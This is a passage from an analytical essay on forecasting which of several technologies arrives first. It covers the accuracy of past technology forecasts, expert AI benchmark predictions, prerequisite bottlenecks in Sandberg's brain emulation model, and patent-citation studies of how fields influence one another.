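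This calculation approximates the probability that one technology arrives before another. It gives the chance that solar is cheaper in a particular year, whereas forecasting arrival requires the first year in which solar becomes cheaper. These can differ because the two costs fluctuate and may cross several times. The calculation also treats the costs as independent and compares modules alone, excluding the cost of installing them or storing the electricity.

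Solar module prices have since fallen faster than the median forecast. In 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, while the model's median for that year is about 27 cents in 2013 dollars. The actual price is still within the 95 per cent range, which goes down to about 6 cents. That price also overstates the underlying progress, because there was a glut and many manufacturers were losing money. American buyers, who faced tariffs, paid considerably more. One technology can't confirm a whole distribution of errors, but on this evidence the wide range was justified.

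### How dated forecasts have turned out

Without a long price record, forecasters have to rely on judgement, scenarios or more elaborate models. The best-known test of such forecasts concerns *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight specialists to grade each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the grader wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

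About 45 per cent of the list passed. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread use of computers in business scored well, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did badly. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, graded the same list and judged that 49 per cent had clearly happened and another 25 per cent had come close.

Whether 45 per cent is a poor result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about 90 to 95 per cent of the innovations to arrive, which would make them very overconfident. He supports this reading with their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted even bets, give or take a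 factor of five. Those odds imply probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given the 100 likelier innovations more than 83 per cent. But he also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same list, so there is no way to tell how hard the predictions were.

Older forecasts were about as accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what had happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise made little difference. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself, so inferring consequences from the order of arrival requires extra caution.

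These studies mostly measured whether a forecast event had happened. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also checked the dates. They counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years and a thirty-year forecast by up to nine. The sample came from a project that, according to co-author Mullins, covered 300 technology forecasts.

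Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts succeeded when the horizon was ten years or less, but only 14 per cent did at longer horizons. Events were as likely to come early as late. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods worked best for predicting when. Once both technologies are likely to arrive, predicting when matters more for forecasting their order.

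Mullins later applied the 30 per cent rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of long-term research. She extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, covering economics and population as well as technology, and could establish the outcome of 435. The results for the five methods with reasonably large samples were:

| Method | Forecasts | Main documents | Success rate | Average error in years, if the event happened |
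|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 3 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 1 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Models | 109 | 5 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 4 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 1 | 16% | 10.1 |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method did better than guessing. Her test doesn't support this conclusion for expert opinion, because it showed only that the success rate was not significantly below 21 per cent, which is no evidence that it was higher. But all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low score may reflect that report more than the use of experts.

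Success rates in this sample barely varied with the horizon, at 34 per cent for ten years, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. But the permitted error grows with the horizon, so the distant forecasts could have had much larger errors. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues had found at long range. The Open Philanthropy Project chose its documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference.

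A different scoring rule can produce much higher scores. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the predictions' accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anybody in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally.

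This threshold is low, and it doesn't penalize forecasts when a technology arrives early. A system that appeared in 2005 counted as a success for a forecast about 2020, although under the 30 per cent rule it would usually have been a failure. The difference between 76 and 14 per cent is therefore weak evidence of the forecasters' relative skill. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies that their sources had failed to predict. Anyone forecasting the order in which technologies will arrive needs that count, because an overlooked technology may arrive before all the ones on the list.

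Forecasts about information technology did best in several of these studies. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in other fields. He suggested that steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for sensing, cyber and command systems and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Their scoring rule may have contributed to the gap, since it rewards technologies that arrive ahead of schedule.

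### Right dates and right order

All these researchers scored forecasts one at a time, but a forecaster can get two dates right and their order wrong. Suppose someone in 2026 predicts A for 2040 and B for 2050. Under the 30 per cent rule, the forecast for A is correct if A arrives between about 2036 and 2044, and the forecast for B is correct if B arrives between about 2043 and 2057. If B arrives in 2043 and A in 2044, both forecasts are correct but the predicted order is wrong. Both forecasts fail if A arrives in 2050 and B in 2070, even though the order is right.

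A direct test would count how often the two events in each pair of dated forecasts happened in the predicted order. If only one event had happened, that event would count as the earlier one. Mullins's database records both the predicted and the actual years, so it could support such a test.

The forecast errors she published allow a rough estimate in the meantime. For events that happened, the errors had a standard deviation of about 7 years with quantitative trend analysis and 10.5 years with expert opinion. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, two events with predicted dates ten years apart will happen in the predicted order about 85 per cent of the time with trend analysis and 75 per cent with expert opinion. For a gap of five years, the figures drop to 70 and 63 per cent. These estimates are probably too high, because they leave out predicted events that never happened.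 Of the 58 expert forecasts in her statistical analysis, only 19 had come true at any date.

### Expert forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI have tended to underestimate its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Late in 2025 it asked how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33 per cent predicted for 2030.

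The set had only 15 problems, so the new score meant five correct answers. The top four earlier systems had solved one each, and three different problems between them. AI systems had therefore improved less than the jump in the best score suggests. But in research published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that specialists and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

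The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later survey on the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but gave eight hours only an even chance by 2030. Each increase is slightly more than one doubling, so the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The forecast date for eight hours also varied by group, from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the public.

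If A is an AI system and correcting an error of this size moves its expected arrival from 2040 to 2035 while B stays at 2050, the probability that A comes first rises from 71 to 80 per cent, as much as a correlation of 0.6 would add. The benchmark results show only that AI reached certain scores earlier than most experts expected. Nobody has measured how far those scores are from the ability to do nearly any intellectual work, so the results don't establish that five years is the right correction.

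## Prerequisites and bottlenecks

The date a technology arrives depends on when each of its prerequisites arrives. An electric car needs a battery, and the battery needs lithium and a factory. A forecaster can draw these dependencies as a network, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the technology that needs it. The prerequisite that arrives last is the bottleneck, and it determines when the technology arrives.

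### All needed or any one

If a technology needs all of its prerequisites, it arrives in the year the last one does, max(*T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ). If any one of several routes is enough, as Gwern argued about flight, it arrives in the year the first route becomes available.

Suppose a technology has three independent prerequisites, each with an even chance of being ready by 2040. The chance that all three are ready by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If they are alternative routes instead, the same estimates give a seven in eight chance that at least one is ready, because the chance that none is ready is one in eight. If the date each one is ready is normally distributed around 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years, the technology has an even chance of arriving by about 2048 when it needs all three, and by about 2032 when it needs only one.

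The effect grows with the number of prerequisites. If ten are needed, the chance that all are ready by 2040 falls to one in 1,024 and doesn't reach one half until about 2055. Shared causes weaken the effect. If the three dates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance that all three prerequisites are ready by 2040 rises to one in four, and the chance that at least one is ready falls to three in four.

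Real networks mix the two rules. Brain emulation needs a scan, a model and a computer, but there may be several ways to scan. Researchers can slice the brain and photograph it with electron microscopes, swell the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its finest connections, or use X-rays. If each method independently has an even chance of being good enough by 2040, the probability that at least one is ready is 7/8. If the model and the computer also have independent even chances, the probability of emulation is 7/32, or about 22 per cent. Counting only electron microscopy would give 12.5 per cent.

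### Bottlenecks that forecasts leave out

Forecasters tend to track the prerequisite with the best data, which for a thinking machine is usually computing power. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) attributes the optimism of its time about human-level AI to the belief that a single computer would match the raw power of a brain within 20 to 30 years, and that software would not lag far behind. It cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain. Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. AI software has improved quickly since then, but brain emulation also needs measurements of living tissue, which faster chips don't provide.

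When a technology has several prerequisites, each one is ready no later than the technology itself, and usually earlier. Suppose a technology requires advances in both computing and neuroscience, and forecasters expect both to be ready in 2040, with standard deviations of 3 and 15 years respectively. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, the later one falls in 2046 on average. A forecaster who considers only computing will therefore predict the technology six years too early on average, even if they forecast computing perfectly.

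Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, applied this reasoning to whole brain emulation. He argued that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies it requires, and that the rest may include some that develop slowly and would hold it back. These bottlenecks can be hard to spot because prerequisites have their own prerequisites. The 2008 emulation roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute has separate entries for fixing and staining the tissue, correcting the geometry of the images and removing noise. If a fast enough microscope arrived in 2035 but nobody could stain a whole human brain evenly until 2055, a graph of microscope speeds would not show the twenty-year delay.

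Alstott also argued that forecasters can identify bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. For example, suppose an emulation needs ten technologies, of which nine will arrive in 2040 and one in 2060, and the forecast of each date has an independent random error with a standard deviation of ten years. The late technology will still have the latest forecast about 67 per cent of the time, whereas a random guess would pick it 10 per cent of the time. If the true gap were only five years, the forecaster would make more mistakes, but each would matter less. Omitting a technology is a bigger problem than noise, because better estimates for the ten listed technologies would not reveal a missing eleventh. Alstott therefore wanted detailed descriptions of the whole network.

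He added that knowing the bottleneck would help researchers choose their work. If a technology's three prerequisites are due in 2040, 2045 and 2060, finishing the last one ten years early brings the technology forward by ten years, but finishing the first one early makes no difference. Finishing the last one twenty years early brings the technology forward by only fifteen years, because the prerequisite due in 2045 then becomes the bottleneck.

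### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put numbers on a short list of prerequisites. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for the uncertain inputs, works out the result and repeats this many times. Each of his 100,000 runs went as follows:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average is near detailed electrophysiology, the electrical behaviour of individual cells and their parts. This level determines the computing power required.
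2. Draw a budget for computing between a million and a billion dollars, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data on computing power per dollar. The hardware arrives when the budget can buy enough of it.
4. Draw a year within the next three decades when industrial-scale scanning research begins, then add the time to success. That time comes from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of ten years, and Sandberg reverses the sign of any negative value.
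5. Draw the time that neuroscientists need to turn scans into models, counted from the same starting year but with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the arrival of emulation.

In the runs where emulation arrived, half the dates fell before 2064, and the middle half lay between 2053 and 2080. The probability of arrival before 2040 was 2.4 per cent.

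In 20 per cent of runs, the curve for computing levelled off too low for emulation ever to arrive. Counting those runs, the probability of emulation by 2064 is about 40 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits the 2008 roadmap with a figure of about 50 per cent for 2064, without mentioning that this excludes the runs in which emulation never arrived. Sandberg warned against treating the 20 per cent as a serious estimate. The 40 per cent figure also depends on his optimistic assumption that neuroscientists can solve the problem of interpreting a scan.

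He did not vary the inputs one at a time, but he did repeat the simulation with different data on computing and with a different curve:

| Computing trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs where hardware never suffices | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older data, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
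| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

An exponential curve gives a later date for emulation, even though it has no ceiling, because it follows the slow long-run trend in computing instead of the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg concluded that other data and curves don't change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his broad finding that the probability could climb from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but hard to accept for the date, which moves by 51 years when he changes the shape of one curve. The older data can also mislead, because they give an earlier median but a lower overall chance of emulation, about 25 per cent by 2059. This is possible because the median covers only the successful runs.

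Scanning was the last prerequisite to arrive in 8 per cent of the main runs, so having a perfect scanner from the start would have changed the date only in those runs. Neuroscience matters much more, and Sandberg found it the hardest input to estimate. He described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, with the advantage that readers can see and change them.

The bottleneck also affects what happens once the first emulation arrives. If hardware comes last, the first emulation uses the project's whole computing budget, and people get years of warning from working emulations of smaller animals. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough may be sudden, and computing may already be so cheap that people can run huge numbers of copies at once. In the most extreme quarter of the runs limited by scanning or neuroscience, a million dollars would pay for several billion emulations,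 although Sandberg was unsure how much weight such cases deserve.

Alstott's warning about incomplete lists applies to this model too. Sandberg calculated that most emulations would use far more energy than a living brain, and some more than the world's current electricity production, but he did not make energy a condition for emulation to arrive. He also set no budget for scanning. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) lists a simulated body and environment as a fourth requirement. Sandberg included this in his definition but did not give it a separate date.

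### Brain emulation since the model

Computing has advanced furthest. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approach the scale of a human brain, though with highly simplified neurons. They find that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one modern chip can supply. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and such a chip holds at most 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to seven chips. Sandberg had counted only processing, because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing power was.

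Scanning has improved greatly for small animals. Researchers have completed connectomes, maps of which neurons connect to which, for adult fruit flies of both sexes. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and contains around 120,000 neurons. Current projects aim for ten times that volume. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

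The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map them for a billion dollars, the top of Sandberg's range for computing, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron. The zebrafish figure may also be too low for a human brain, since mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated to trace.

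The greatest difficulty is turning a map of the brain's wiring, or connectome, into a working model. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain in 2024 without this information. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted one overall constant by trial and error, and the model still reproduced simple behaviours. This is encouraging for modelling flies, whose wiring varies little between individuals, but Mineault notes that learning shapes the cortex of mammals far more.

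Recordings of living brains could supply the missing information. Since 2008, the amount of neural activity that researchers can record at once has grown about a hundredfold. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously and individually. The best results are about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae, half the nervous system in roundworms and roughly 1 per cent of the neurons in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in whole mammalian brains, whereas a dead brain stays still for as long as the scan takes. Their strategy is to learn in small animals how structure determines activity, then apply the rule to maps of larger brains.

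Public claims have exceeded what this work has shown. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes how Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and announced plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The company had published the code for the brain model, which was based on Shiu's, but not for the new part, the connection to the body. After the release of a male fly connectome in 2026, hobbyists made virtual flies that appeared to play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of one said that it had learned only one track of a music game and could not play others. Simulating a full loop from the senses to movement with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

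These results suggest that measurement and neuroscience, more than computing, now hold emulation back. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports a similar conclusion from a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, although that review concerns a more demanding goal, copies that scientists keep updating from a living person. In Sandberg's main runs, hardware arrived last more often than not. The new evidence doesn't refute this, because if an emulation has to include the chemistry inside each cell, today's simulations with simplified neurons are a poor guide to how much more computing power is needed.

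Specialists still give vague dates for human brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away, and respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected it in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all.

A Stanford project to model the human brain may not fit Sandberg's list. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that scientists intend to train the model on data they will collect over five years, and that its usefulness and feasibility are still in question. Whether this could become an alternative route depends on what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the causes inside the brain as well as the resulting behaviour, so a trained model that only predicted a person's responses would be a simulation.

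### Maps of possible technologies

Alstott asked for a detailed map of what one technology needs. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a "metatechnological map" of technologies in general. The proposal responds to Bostrom, who compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Ćirković objects that invention isn't a blind draw, because technologies depend on one another. Researchers could therefore chart them like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where each discovery opens up others, and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them.

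His main analogy is a car mechanic, who can repair a machine with tens of thousands of parts using a simplified mental picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. This is a good argument against demanding a complete map, but the mechanic's picture comes from cars that people have already designed, built and repaired, whereas nobody has seen the finished tree of technology.

Ćirković also argues that technology must always be mappable, because engineers develop it in steps they can justify from established or neighbouring technologies. Often they can justify a step only afterwards. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges in glass tubes, and within months doctors were using them to look at broken bones. A map drawn in 1894 could have included the tubes and photographic plates, but it would have shown no route from them to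 a picture of a living patient's skeleton.

Ćirković anticipates the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map, and that if nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge must be weak. He answers with famous misjudgements, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and puts the burden of proof on the critic. He concedes that this does not prove the problem solvable. The examples may help the critic, since an expert who thought something impossible would have left it off the map.

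Researchers have mapped existing technologies with some success. *Mapping Technology Space by Normalizing Patent Networks* (2015) used 3.9 million patents to measure how closely fields are related and found significant links between only a few pairs. The histories of 2.8 million inventors supported the map, because people who worked in two fields tended to work in closely related ones. But closeness has no direction, so two closely related fields may share inventors without either being a prerequisite of the other. The map also depends on how distance is measured, since the twelve measures compared in *Measuring Technological Distance for Patent Mapping* (2015) produced maps with different structures.

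Even a partial map can rule out some orders of arrival. If every route to technology B passes through technology A, B cannot arrive before A, whatever else the map leaves out. Three technologies can arrive in six orders. If B needs A, only three of those are possible, and if C also needs B, only the order A, B, C remains.

The claim that every route requires A may be wrong, since an undiscovered route may bypass A. In 1894, a year before X-rays were discovered, a forecaster might have said that seeing a broken bone in a living patient required cutting the patient open. Claims about dependence are safer when they refer to abilities instead of particular devices. Sandberg, for example, required a sufficiently detailed scan but did not specify the machine. A new kind of microscope can't overturn the claim that copying a particular brain requires detailed information about that brain. That claim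 is enough to exclude a scenario in which emulated scientists invent the first method of reading a human brain in sufficient detail.

Nobody has shown that AI, brain emulation or molecular nanotechnology strictly requires either of the others, so known prerequisites don't rule out any of the six orders in which the three could reach their thresholds.

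## How one technology speeds up or slows down another

One technology can speed up another without being a prerequisite for it. Biologists mapped the nervous system of a roundworm by hand in the 1980s, so such a map doesn't require AI. But software that traces neurons has since let them reconstruct far larger pieces of brain than they could have by hand. A forecaster therefore has to ask how much one technology helps or hinders another, and from what date.

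### Channels of influence

A new technology may be a tool for making another. James Watt's early steam engines leaked steam until 1775, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson adapted his method of boring cannon to make cylinders that fitted the piston closely. A new technology may also become a component of another. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and American shops were selling pocket transistor radios by the end of 1954.

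Work on one technology can produce knowledge that speeds up another, even when no device passes between them. Charles Townes worked on radar during the Second World War, then used what he had learned about microwaves to build the maser, the forerunner of the laser. A technology can also make another's inputs cheaper. Smelting aluminium uses a lot of electricity, and the company that became Alcoa was the first customer of the Niagara Falls power station in 1895.

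One technology can also speed up another indirectly, by creating demand for a component that both use. Sales of the component pay for the design and production work that makes it cheaper. Video games helped AI in this way. People who wanted better games bought graphics chips by the million, and in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

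Technologies hinder one another too. They compete for money and talent. In the early 1970s, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission ended its work on molten-salt reactors while spending heavily on another design, the liquid-metal fast breeder. Sometimes one technology replaces another that is still being developed. Bell Labs spent decades developing a hollow metal pipe to carry telephone calls as very short radio waves and tested it in New Jersey in the 1970s, but optical fibre did the same job better.

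Public backlash against one technology can slow related ones. Fear of fallout from weapons tests helped turn Americans against Project Plowshare, a plan to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The government closed the project in 1977. More recently, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If opposition to AI makes computing scarce, it will also slow any brain emulation project that needs the same data centres.

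One technology often both helps and hinders another. AI gives brain researchers better software for tracing neurons, but AI companies also compete for the chips and engineers that a brain emulation project would need. The net effect can change over time, because competition for engineers begins as soon as AI companies start hiring, while the software helps only once it works.

### Influence before and after arrival

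Suppose technology A has a constant 5 per cent chance of arriving each year and technology B a constant 3 per cent chance. If we treat these as continuous rates, so that the two never arrive at the same moment, the probability that A arrives first is 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5 per cent. The mean wait for B is 1/0.03, or about 33 years.

Suppose A's arrival quadruples B's yearly chance to 12 per cent. Once A has arrived, the mean wait for B is about 8 years instead of 33, and the probability that B follows within ten years rises from 26 to 70 per cent. Counting the cases in which B comes first, B's mean wait from today falls from 33 years to about 18. This shortens the gap between the two arrivals when A comes first, but the probability that A comes first is still 62.5 per cent, because A can't have this effect on B until the order is already settled. The same is true if the yearly chances vary.

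Unfinished work on one technology can change which comes first. If partial progress on A already doubles B's yearly chance to 6 per cent, the probability that A comes first drops to 5/11, or about 45 per cent, and B becomes more likely to come first. If A instead draws away so many engineers that B's chance falls to 1 per cent, the probability that A comes first is 83 per cent. Nick Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for the helpful kind of link, in which work towards one technology tends to bring about another.

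Whether a technology's influence comes before or after its arrival depends on the threshold for arrival. If AI arrives only when it can do nearly any intellectual work, then everything today's systems do for brain research comes before arrival and could change which technology arrives first. With a lower threshold, such as the first commercially useful chatbot, the same effects would come after arrival.

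A funder who thinks A will soon make work on B much cheaper may postpone spending on B, as in the earlier example of buying microscopes now and leaving the tracing until later. The delay lowers B's chance of coming first, even though A has not yet made that work any cheaper.

### Evidence from patents

Researchers also use patent citations to estimate influence across many technologies. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) used 1.8 million US patents to test whether invention in one field predicts later invention in the fields that build on it. The study estimated how strongly each field drew on every other, and with what delay, from citation patterns between 1975 and 1994. It then combined these estimates with the recent output of the cited fields to predict patenting from 1995 to 2004.

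In one example, chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar patenting rates from 1975 to 1984. About a quarter of the citations that nuclear and X-ray inventors made to other fields went to electrical measuring and testing, and coatings inventors relied to a similar degree on a miscellaneous group of chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much more in the chemical group than in electrical measuring. After 1995, coatings grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

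Across 36 broad fields, the predictions accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in patenting. This figure overstates how well the method works, because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field with its own long-run level and removed changes common to all fields, upstream patenting accounted for 14 per cent. In that comparison, a 10 per cent rise in predicted patenting went with a rise in actual patenting of about 8.5 per cent for the broad fields and 3 to 4 per cent for 353 narrower classes. Most of the influence on each class came from its ten most important upstream classes, so rapid growth in one area doesn't increase patenting equally in all others.

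In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020), Pichler, Lafond and Farmer predicted growth in patenting, which is harder to predict than the level of patenting because it is much less persistent. They used 9.8 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, with over 91 million citations, in about 650 fields. A field's growth rate was clearly correlated with the average growth rate of the fields it cited, and the correlation tended to strengthen over the decades. The correlation disappeared when they redirected the citations to other fields at random.

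Their model makes the growth of knowledge in field *i* depend on research effort there and on existing knowledge in every field it draws on:

new knowledge in *i* per year = *θ*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ^*α* × ∏ⱼ *K*ⱼ^(*βW*ᵢⱼ)

*R*ᵢ is the research effort in field *i*, *K*ⱼ the stock of knowledge in field *j*, and *W*ᵢⱼ the share of field *i*'s citations that go to field *j*, including citations to itself. The constant *θ*ᵢ allows for some fields being easier than others, *α* measures the return to effort, and *β* measures how strongly new knowledge depends on old.

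In a two-field example, research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in the first field and 5 per cent in the second, with *α* and *β* both at 0.5. If each field draws only on its own knowledge, that knowledge grows at the same rates in the long run. If each takes half its knowledge from the other, the rates become 2.75 and 4.25 per cent. Raising the growth of effort in the first field from 2 to 4 per cent then lifts knowledge growth in the second from 4.25 to 4.75 per cent, even though effort there still grows by 5 per cent. Pichler and colleagues estimated *β* at between 0.85 and 0.94 from the patent data. If *β* were above 1, a growing stock of knowledge would produce ever faster growth.

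To test its forecasts, they fitted the network model to data up to 2002 and predicted each field's yearly patents from 2003 to 2017. They compared its errors with those of standard models that extrapolate each field's own history. When they gave the network model the true future growth of neighbouring fields, its average error was 28 percentage points smaller. No forecaster has that information, so the more useful result is that its average error was still 20 points smaller without it. A 20-point reduction means, for example, missing the actual number of patents by 40 per cent instead of 60. The network model did better on average in 63 per cent of fields, but significantly worse in 18 per cent.

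These results concern the number of patents, which Benson and Magee found only weakly predicts how fast a technology's performance improves. Some of the estimated links are also hard to believe. In one version of the model, research on diagnosis and surgery contributed more to growth in multipurpose hand tools than research on hand tools did. The model also leaves out the emergence of breakthrough technologies because its list of fields is fixed. For a technology like molecular nanotechnology, a forecaster has to rely on specialists' judgements of influence, which cross-impact analysis arranges in a matrix.

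Patent texts can also show which fields are related. In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) sorted 6.5 million patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021 into 128 sectors and measured the links between sectors by the abstracts' wording and by citations. By the citation measure, a 10 per cent rise in patenting in connected sectors went with a rise of about 1.2 per cent in a sector's own patenting, after taking account of its accumulated patents, the size of its inventor teams and the number of firms applying. That is much less than Acemoglu and colleagues found, though the figures aren't directly comparable.

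A sudden rise in inventiveness in neighbouring sectors had an effect within about five years, which then faded. Stronger connections to the whole network took more than five years to have an effect, but that effect lasted longer. Both effects appeared only in recent decades, so a forecaster who uses a rate of influence from the 1980s may underestimate the current one. The model also allows for harmful influence, for instance when neighbouring sectors drive up the cost of research or duplicate one another's work.

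### Why correlated patenting does not prove influence

Cheaper computing helps many fields at once, so a study of patents might show a strong link between medical imaging and drug design even if neither field had learned from the other. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore such common shocks may mistake them for the spread of knowledge. They therefore measured each sector against the average for the year, and their results held up when they let common shocks affect some sectors more than others. A cause that affects only a few neighbouring fields, such as a new government cancer programme, is harder to rule out.

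Acemoglu and colleagues partly separated the influence of upstream fields, the ones a technology draws on, from other causes of its growth. They fixed the network before the period they were predicting and counted only upstream patents at least a year old. They also compared upstream fields with the fields that use the technology. If demand or a regional boom were the real cause, growth in both should predict the technology's patenting equally well. The upstream fields predicted it better. But the results depended on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data, so they may largely describe one unusual boom.

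Citations are imperfect evidence of influence, even in a single case. Applicants sometimes leave out earlier patents for strategic reasons, and the outcome of an application depends partly on who examines it. Events that changed access to one technology for reasons unrelated to progress in the others would provide stronger evidence. In 1956, for example, an American antitrust settlement forced the Bell System to license its existing patents free of charge. If other companies' inventions then increased more in the affected fields than in similar ones, a shared boom would be a less likely explanation for the increase.

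### Steps that do not get faster

Suppose tracing neurons takes 70 per cent of the time needed to map a piece of brain, while slicing and imaging take 30 per cent. If software makes tracing ten times faster, the project needs 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so the whole becomes 2.7 times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

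If tracing takes 70 per cent of a project's time and slicing and imaging take the rest, making tracing ten times faster speeds up the whole project only 2.7 times. Slicing and imaging then take up 81 per cent of the remaining time, so a second tenfold improvement in tracing raises the overall speed-up only to about 3.3. Even instant tracing would make the project only 3.3 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

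The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the amount of work in each stays the same, but teams can often rearrange the work. If tracing becomes easy, for example, researchers might accept blurrier images that they can produce faster, and use the tracing software to compensate for the lower quality. People who expect AI to speed up research enormously and people who expect bottlenecks disagree largely about how much rearranging is possible.

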